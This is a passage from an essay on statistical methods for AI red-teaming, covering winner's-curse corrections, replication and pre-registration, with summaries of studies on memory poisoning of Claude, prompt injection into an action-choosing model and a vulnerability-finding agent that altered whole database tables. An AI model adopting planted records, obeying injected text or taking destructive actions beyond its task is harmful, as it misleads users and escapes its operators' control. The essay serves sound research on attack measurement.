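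*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) turns the conditional approach into a test for independent p-values, in which the smallest must be below α times the next smallest. Against a known baseline of 20%, the one-sided p-values for 11 and 8 successes are 0.0006 and 0.032. The first is less than 5% of the second, so the best attack passes. It would fail if the runner-up had 10 successes (p = 0.0026). An attack can therefore fail the test because another did nearly as well, though that is not a good reason to doubt that either works.

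**Bootstrapping the whole selection** simulates the sweep. The researcher draws 20 runs with replacement from each cell's results, picks the variant with the highest new score, and records how far that score exceeds the variant's original score. The average excess over thousands of repetitions estimates the inflation, which resampling only the winning cell would miss. In the example, the correction is about 7 points, which lowers the winner's score to roughly 48%.

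The bootstrap treats the observed differences between settings as if they were real, so it understates how often the top setting wins by chance. Berman and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap fails when the best true rates are tied, even in large samples. Such ties occur in a sweep where no setting works. Modified versions draw fewer runs in each resample, but their results depend heavily on that number, and there is little theory to guide the choice.

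| Correction | Winner's estimated rate | Runs per arm for a follow-up | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 29 | The researcher would have reported this variant whatever it scored |
| Conditional inference | 53% | 31 | Cells are independent, and only the ranking decided the choice |
| Bootstrap | 48% | about 44 | The true differences resemble the observed ones |
| Shrinkage | 35% | about 130 | The true rates come from one common distribution |

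The follow-up sizes assume a baseline of 20%. If the winner's true rate were 40%, the correct size would be 81, which none of the methods gives. Reporting two or three of these estimates would be more honest than picking one, especially after seeing them.

Another option is to split the existing data, choosing the winner on half of each cell's runs and estimating its rate on the other half. This removes the bias, but in the example it leaves only ten runs for each task. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results. Newer methods add random noise to the selection instead of setting runs aside. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to top-ranked models on leaderboards. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that a noisy selection may miss the best candidate.

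Berman and colleagues compared these families of methods in simulations and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were similar, and the uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was much better than the others. Most of their simulations had only two treatments and normally distributed outcomes, so the ranking may not hold for a dozen attack settings with a few success-or-failure trials each. They also point out that the right correction depends on the decision. A red team that publishes the success rate needs the correction, but one that only wants to know which attack to try next can take the one with the highest score, because the inflation of that score doesn't affect the choice.

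Like the permutation test, these methods need the results of every setting and are hard to apply to a forward search.

### An effect that shrank when repeated

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a large exploratory effect followed by a replication. The study concerns a weakness that attackers of AI agents could exploit, in which a false note in an agent's memory may later come back looking like a verified record. Bronder planted a wrong colour code for a named item in a conversation with Claude Opus 5, then asked the model for the item's code. The model could answer or abstain, and an answer that matched the planted code counted as an adoption.

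In the exploratory first study, the model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a record returned by a tool, and in 0 of 22 scorable trials when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. A preregistered replication of this comparison four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24 (one-sided Fisher p = 0.0047).

| | Tool record | Assistant's message | Difference | h | h with the adjustment for zero |
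|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory study | 14/24 (58%) | 0/22 | 58 points | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| Replication | 7/24 (29%) | 0/24 | 29 points | 1.14 | 0.94 |

The effect is real by the standard Bronder set in advance, and large by Cohen's labels in both studies. But the difference in percentage points halved from the first study to the second, while h fell by only about a third. The odds ratio is infinite in both studies, so it doesn't show this change.

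The winner's curse probably explains only part of the drop, even though Bronder chose to repeat what the paper calls the largest contrast of the first study. That study had four arms. If all four had been equally good, picking the best would have inflated its rate by only about 10 points on average, and the drop was 29. Bronder also didn't pick the highest-scoring arm, a version of the tool record with added warnings, including a label that marked it as unchecked, which scored 15 of 24.

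Ordinary sampling error could account for much of the rest. Bronder reports two unplanned tests. A two-sided Fisher test of 14/24 against 7/24 gives p = 0.080, and a test that compares trials with the same combination of correct and planted codes gives p = 0.021. The whole drop came from two of the three colour codes. Out of 8 trials each, adoptions fell from 8 to 5 for one code and from 4 to 0 for another, and stayed at 2 for the third.

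The replication also used new item identifiers and ran on a different date, and the company offered no way to check whether the model version was the same. The new identifiers could plausibly have affected the result. In an earlier technical check, Bronder sent 36 pairs of requests that differed only in their identifiers, and safety refusals fell from 34 to 9. That check used a different version of the task, so it shows that identifiers can affect refusals, but not that they did in the replication.

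The replication was large enough to detect the smaller effect. If the true adoption rates are 29% and zero, a one-sided Fisher test with 24 trials per arm has about 87% power. Sizing the replication from the exploratory h of 1.74 would have given about 6 trials per arm and about 6% power at those rates. Bronder based the power calculation for the next study on the replication's rate of 7/24.

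## What does pre-registration add, and what should a red-teaming study register?

Correcting a winning setting's score requires results from every setting tested and an assumption about how the researcher chose the winner. The researcher can avoid both requirements by keeping the winning setting fixed and running it again, because the new success rate isn't inflated by the luck that put the setting first. Pre-registration is a dated record of the hypotheses, design and analysis, made before the new data exist. It lets readers check that the researcher fixed them in advance.

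### What a registration fixes and what it proves

Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* takes its standard for an ideal plan from earlier work by Wicherts and colleagues. The plan should describe every step from hypothesis to report, allow only one reading of each step, and rule out any other steps. "We will test whether longer conversations help" fails all three requirements because it doesn't specify the judge, the cut-off for "longer" or the goals.

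A registry's date proves that a plan existed on that day, but not that nobody had seen the data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI give an unusually complete history of one registration in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave after release. They registered tests of whether their forecasts beat two simpler ones, one based on the previous model's rates and the other on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

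| Stage | p against previous rates | p against chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes not yet inspected | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April version followed improvements to the forecasting method. The researchers report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but the data existed by then, so readers have to trust them on this. They later found a programming error in one of the simpler forecasts and a rate mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000. Correcting these errors made their own method look worse. They write that the final 0.047 "should not be described as confirmatory". The dated record also shows that the only forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative, which readers could not tell from the last row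 alone.

### Running a frozen setting again

Let *S* be the setting the researcher picks after the sweep, and suppose it turns out to be setting *s*, with true success rate *p*<sub>*s*</sub>. If the new runs are independent of the sweep, their measured rate satisfies

$$E(\text{new rate}\mid S=s)=p_s$$

The sweep's own rate for *S* tends to be too high because of the winner's curse. In the invented sweep, the winner's expected score falls from 35% to 20% in a confirmatory run, and the chance that a large-sample test wrongly favours it falls from 14% to 2.5%.

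The argument holds however the researcher chose the setting, including by a forward search or a hunch from reading transcripts, where exact corrections fail. A researcher who runs confirmation tests on three settings from the sweep needs to correct for only those three tests. The baseline also needs new runs, because the original baseline may have been low by chance, making the gap look worth following up.

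New runs do not fix a biased judge or a broken baseline, or the inflation that comes from publishing only significant results.

### New runs or new goals

Repeating the winning setting on the same goals can give a very different result from repeating it on goals held back before the sweep. Suppose the model's responses have no randomness, and each of the twelve variants always works on its own random fifth of all possible goals. In a sweep over 20 goals, the best variant again scores about 35%. Repeating it on those 20 goals gives exactly the same score every time, but on new goals it scores 20% on average.

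In this case, the luck comes from how well the variant happens to match the goals. At the other extreme, all goals are equally hard and the luck comes entirely from the model's responses, so both methods bring the score back to 20%. Real sweeps fall somewhere between. A sweep with the model's temperature set to zero is close to the first case, and rerunning the old goals may add almost no new information.

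| Confirmatory data | Luck it removes | What the result generalises to |
|---|---|---|
| New runs, same goals | In the model's responses | This setting on these goals and this model |
| New runs, held-out goals | In the responses and the choice of goals | Other goals of the same kind, on this model |
| New runs on a later model | In the responses, and quirks of one model | Whether the effect transfers to that model |

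The drawback of splitting the goals is that the sweep has fewer to search on. The MLCommons benchmark chose its attack configurations on only about 15 prompts. If the researcher looks at results on the held-out goals and then changes the attack, those goals are no longer held out. A split registered in advance is more convincing than one that first appears in the finished paper.

### The free choices in an experiment on AI agents

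*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that a researcher can adjust until the desired result appears. Vaccaro wrote the list for behavioural experiments, in which language models play economic games or answer psychology questions, but nearly all of it applies to red teaming.

| Stage | Choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | Switching version after seeing the first results |
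| Tools and environment | 5 | Clearing the agent's memory between runs, or not |
| Prompts | 5 | Rewording until the expected result appears |
| Design | 3 | Deciding afterwards which scenarios to include |
| Handling of responses | 4 | Retrying refusals, dropping them or counting them |
| Analysis | 6 | Trying several measures of success and reporting the best |
| Reporting | 3 | Leaving out the pilot studies |

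To show how much these choices multiply, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for 2,430 specifications. An anchoring index of zero means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The specifications ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. A researcher could even have selected three models that showed the effect and reported that it held "across three models", as if that were a robustness check.

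The simulation shows how much scope researchers have to select a result, but not how much of the spread in results is due to chance. The nine models and five questions may well differ in how strongly they produce anchoring, and averaging over all of them would give one stable answer. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real.

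Researchers using Vaccaro's template register the exact model version, the date of access, the text-generation settings and the full text of every prompt. If a language model acts as judge, they also register its version, its instructions and a rule for refused or garbled responses. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis.

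The template allows a design to change during the study if the researcher writes the rule for changing it in advance. In one of its examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%. Exploratory work doesn't need such rules, but it must be labeled as exploratory.

### Waiting for the next model

Ordinary registration has a weakness when the subject is a language model that is already available, because a researcher can run the experiment and see the result before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the full procedure and a list of eligible model families, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model was not yet out at registration, nobody outside the developer can have tuned the procedure to it.

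The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models read pairs of food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories, which was the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a configuration as manipulating the result if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. Then they checked whether the same configuration did so again on the next model.

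| Task | Manipulated results | Carried over to the next model | Share of all usable cells over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) | 24% |

Most of these results come from models that had already been released when the team registered the study. In the registered test, one of the seven configurations that had manipulated the previous model also worked on the new one, Grok 4.20.

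The last column, counted from the paper's published grid of results, shows that a food-diary configuration that crossed the line on one model crossed it on the next about as often as any configuration did. Luck would produce the same pattern, and the line was low enough for luck to matter. A significance test with 100 diary pairs requires 59%, which only two of the 44 results reached. Any fresh data would probably have shown that most of these results were luck. With the peer reviews, crossing the line once roughly doubled the chance of crossing it again, so some prompts apparently did push several models towards the false answer. Requiring results to repeat on a new model still ruled out most of the peer-review results, but not all.

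Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who registers whichever configuration has worked best so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of the manipulations. They also added real effects to the food-diary data, and the protocol detected them about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

In red teaming, the protocol suits claims about language models in general, such as "longer conversations weaken refusals". It is less suited to findings about a single model, because an attack that fails on the next model may still have worked on the first, and a developer who has to fix the first model needs to know that.

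### A clean result from three runs per arm

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports a failed pilot study and the two registered studies that followed. Moutesidis wanted to know what a checking stage contributes to an AI agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. Before a finding goes into the agent's report, a second model checks it against the evidence, and fixed rules apply the verdict.

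The pilot compared the full system with four versions that each had one safeguard removed. Each of the five arms had three runs on a practice application built to be insecure. Every run of the full system had higher precision, the share of reported findings that are real, than every run without the checking stage. The first write-up called this comparison "clean".

The six runs from two arms can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. In two of the 20, every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other, so chance alone completely separates a given pair of arms one time in ten. Five arms make ten pairs, so we would expect one complete separation by chance, which is the number the pilot had.

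Moutesidis had a language model critique the pilot, and it found other problems. The scoring rules were written after the runs and tuned to their findings. Repackaging the evidence for the judge moved the full system from worst of the five arms to best. One arm's instructions told the agent that it was in a controlled experiment. The count of zero safety incidents in 15 runs included one run that nobody had measured.

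The registered study compared just two arms, with and without the checking stage, in ten runs each. The runs followed a random order fixed beforehand, and each started from a clean state. The plan allowed runs to be excluded only for infrastructure failures, and no such failures occurred.

| Endpoint | With checking | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings suppressed before the report (primary), median | 2 | 0 | 0.00003, one-sided |
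| Findings reported as less severe than the evidence supported (primary), total | 17 | 15 | 0.85 |
| Findings reported, median | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Precision, median | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.0087, one-sided |
| Share of a fixed list of vulnerabilities found, median | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The smallest p-value is the least informative, because the checking stage exists to suppress findings and removing it was almost bound to reduce suppression. The precision result matters more, and its p-value of 0.0087 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all five endpoints. But the precision scores come from a judge in the same model family as the agent, and the human check that Moutesidis registered had not yet taken place. The two arms' scores also overlap. The pilot was probably right about the direction of the effect, though three runs per arm were too few to show it.

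Moutesidis lists six departures from the plan. Four had little bearing on the comparison: incomplete removal of practice credentials from stored evidence, a new software behaviour that affected both arms, a leftover file that nearly put data in the wrong run, and a suspected outside connection that had not happened. In another, one run briefly held more extracted data than it should have, then replaced it with a smaller sample. The departure that matters most for the statistics came after run 11, when both arms got an extra safety instruction because agents had altered whole database tables. The full system suppressed more findings than the other arm both before the change (median 2 against 0) and after it (median 5 against 0).

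This study removed the second model and the fixed rules together, so it couldn't separate their effects. A registered 2 × 2 factorial experiment separated them by testing all four combinations, with five runs per combination on each of two practice applications, 40 runs in all.

| | Neither | Rules only | Second model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings the second model suppressed | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
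| Median precision, first application | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| True findings kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |

The second model alone increased suppression (p = 0.004 after Holm's correction), while the rules alone suppressed nothing. The test for an interaction in precision gave p = 0.72, but with only five runs per cell, it could have missed a large interaction.

Moutesidis had set a criterion in advance that the full system must keep at least 90% of true findings, with 95% confidence, and the system missed it. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. To pass, it could have lost at most three. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the bound treats the findings as independent although they came from ten runs on two applications. Without a registered floor, Moutesidis could easily have reported 93.8% as a success.

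### Registered contrasts and exploratory continuations

Two attack studies from 2026 show how researchers can label planned and unplanned results. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) planted malicious text in the data read by Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and reports a probability for each. They registered 0.02 as the smallest effect of interest, meaning that a change in wording had to raise the probability of the attacker's action by at least that much to count as practically important.

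One wording that Wu and Lim expected to help lowered the probability by 0.0025. A stronger version raised it by 0.0030, with a 95% interval from 0.0010 to 0.0054. The probability rose for 25 of the 30 attacker goals (sign test, p = 0.0003). Researchers who looked only at p-values could have presented this as a finding. Because of the threshold they had registered, Wu and Lim instead report the effect as probably real but too small to matter.

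They also ran an automated search, with a fixed rule for proposing and accepting changes. For each of 510 cases, they froze the best attack found and tested it with five new calls. The average probability of the attacker's action rose by 0.041 during the search and by 0.035 on the new calls, so selection inflated the gain only slightly. Jev gave almost the same probabilities whenever the researchers repeated an attack, so the search had little random variation to select from. The number of cases in which the attack succeeded in at least three of five calls rose from 9 to 18. The new calls used the same 510 cases, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on other cases. The researchers later analyzed what the 18 successes had in common and labeled that analysis "exploratory".

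Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a model to write attacks and measured how diverse they remained, relative to a starting level of 1. Before training began, Tava recorded which two measurements would be the main ones, both ending at round 12. By that round, diversity had fallen to 0.496 when the target model stayed fixed and to 0.891 when the target was trained too, a difference of 0.395. Tava then continued training to round 24, where the difference shrank to 0.033, with an interval that includes zero.

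Tava decided to continue past round 12 after seeing the results, and so labels everything after that round exploratory. Those later rounds showed that training the target delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it, which corrects the impression left by the registered comparison. Readers can use the label to see how the researcher came to make a comparison, but it doesn't settle which result to believe.

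Registration also couldn't make up for having one training run per arm. The two arms had identical setups for the first two rounds, yet they already differed by 0.16 after the second. The reported intervals cover variation between requests, not between training runs, so even the registered difference of 0.395 is less certain than its interval suggests.

### Objections and replies

Many registrations are too vague to constrain the analysis. Maziarz cites one study in which about half of pre-registered psychology experiments did not report all their planned hypotheses, and another that found frequent undisclosed deviations. In economics, detailed analysis plans seem to reduce selective analysis. This is a reason to write detailed plans and compare them with the finished papers.

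Maziarz further objects that even a perfect plan leaves the researcher free to choose a design that is likely to give a novel result, which he calls "pre-hacking". A red team could register a model, a judge and a set of goals that all suit its attack, then honestly confirm the effect. The confirmed rate would be accurate for those conditions but a poor guide to others. Vaccaro suggests registering a range of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results. This helps if the range is not also chosen to suit the attack.

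Trying hundreds of settings in private and registering the best one follows the method's recommendations, provided the registered runs are new, so critics worry about private piloting more than they should. The danger is running the confirmatory test several times and reporting only the one that worked. Twenty private registrations of useless variants, each with a 2.5% chance of passing, would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Some registries block near-duplicates or make every registration public after a delay. A determined liar can still get around these rules, but only by leaving a false record.

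Companies can change a model without changing its name. Wu and Lim required one exact version and treated any mismatch as a failed call, but not every provider reports versions that precisely. Running baseline and variant in random order over the same period protects the comparison between them, because any change to the model affects both. It can't make the new results comparable with the earlier sweep, and Bronder's replication may have had the same problem.

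When an attack adapts to each reply, researchers can't register its wording in advance, but they can register the procedure by specifying who or what the attacker is, how many tries it gets, what feedback it receives and when it stops. The success rate then describes that procedure, which must start afresh for each goal. Human red teamers are harder to hold constant because they learn from one goal to the next.

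The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that pre-registration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone suspicious can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easy to search for a result, and that published code reproduces only the final version of an experiment, not the failures before it. An independent replication on new goals is better evidence than any registration, though registration can partly substitute for it when nobody repeats the study. But rerunning the original code on the original goals can reproduce a result that was due to luck, and in practice few people check.

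Publishing plans for attacks may also be dangerous. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, warns that a public registry could draw attention to hazardous research and pressure researchers to publish results they should keep private. It concludes that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits. A red team can avoid most of this problem by registering the statistical plan openly and publishing only a cryptographic hash of the attack text. The hash is a short fingerprint of the file that would reveal any later change.

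### A registration for the twelve-variant sweep

Suppose a researcher has tested twelve variants and a baseline on the same 20 goals, with one run per goal. The baseline succeeded 4 times. Variant 7, which puts the request in a formal tone, had the most successes, 11. Before the sweep, the researcher had randomly set aside 160 other goals from the same list. The registration, filed after the sweep and before any run on those 160 goals, could look like this.

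| Item | What the researcher registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | Variant 7 has a higher success rate than the baseline on this model, for goals like those on the list |
| Settings tried | Baseline 4; variants 1 to 12: 6, 3, 8, 4, 5, 7, 11, 2, 4, 6, 5, 4 successes out of 20. No other settings, models or judges |
| Selection rule | The variant with the most successes, with ties broken at random |
| Frozen setting | Exact attack text (or its hash), number of turns and tries, model version, temperature |
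| New runs | One run per held-out goal under variant 7 and one under the baseline, 320 in all, in random order within two days |
| Judge | Two people apply a written guide to every response without seeing the attack or the setting; a third settles disagreements |
| Primary test | McNemar's exact test, two-sided, at 0.05, reported with the difference in success rates and its 95% interval |
| Sample size | 160 goals, for about 80% power if the true rates are 20% and 35% |
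| Exclusions | Repeat a run once after a technical error; if it fails again, drop that goal from both settings. Refusals and unreadable responses count as failures |
| Stopping rule | No results examined until all 320 runs are finished. If the model version changes first, discard everything unread and start again |
| Other analyses | Labelled exploratory, including results by type of goal |

The sample size is based on the smallest rise the researcher would care about, 15 points, rather than the 35-point gap in the sweep. The calculation assumes that success on a goal under one setting is independent of success under the other. The same goals probably tend to be easy under both, in which case the power is higher.

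People judge the responses because the sweep may have selected a variant that the automated judge scores too highly. Judging 320 responses takes a few days. The blinding is imperfect because the human judges may still guess the setting from the style of a response.

The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate as they come in. A researcher who ran a large-sample test after every 40 goals and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would have a false-positive rate of about 13% instead of 5%.

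Suppose variant 7 succeeds on 48 of the 160 goals and the baseline on 32. On 34 goals only the variant works, and on 18 only the baseline does. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.04. The paper would report a rise of 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 19. It would give the sweep's 35 points only as the exploratory result that led to the test.
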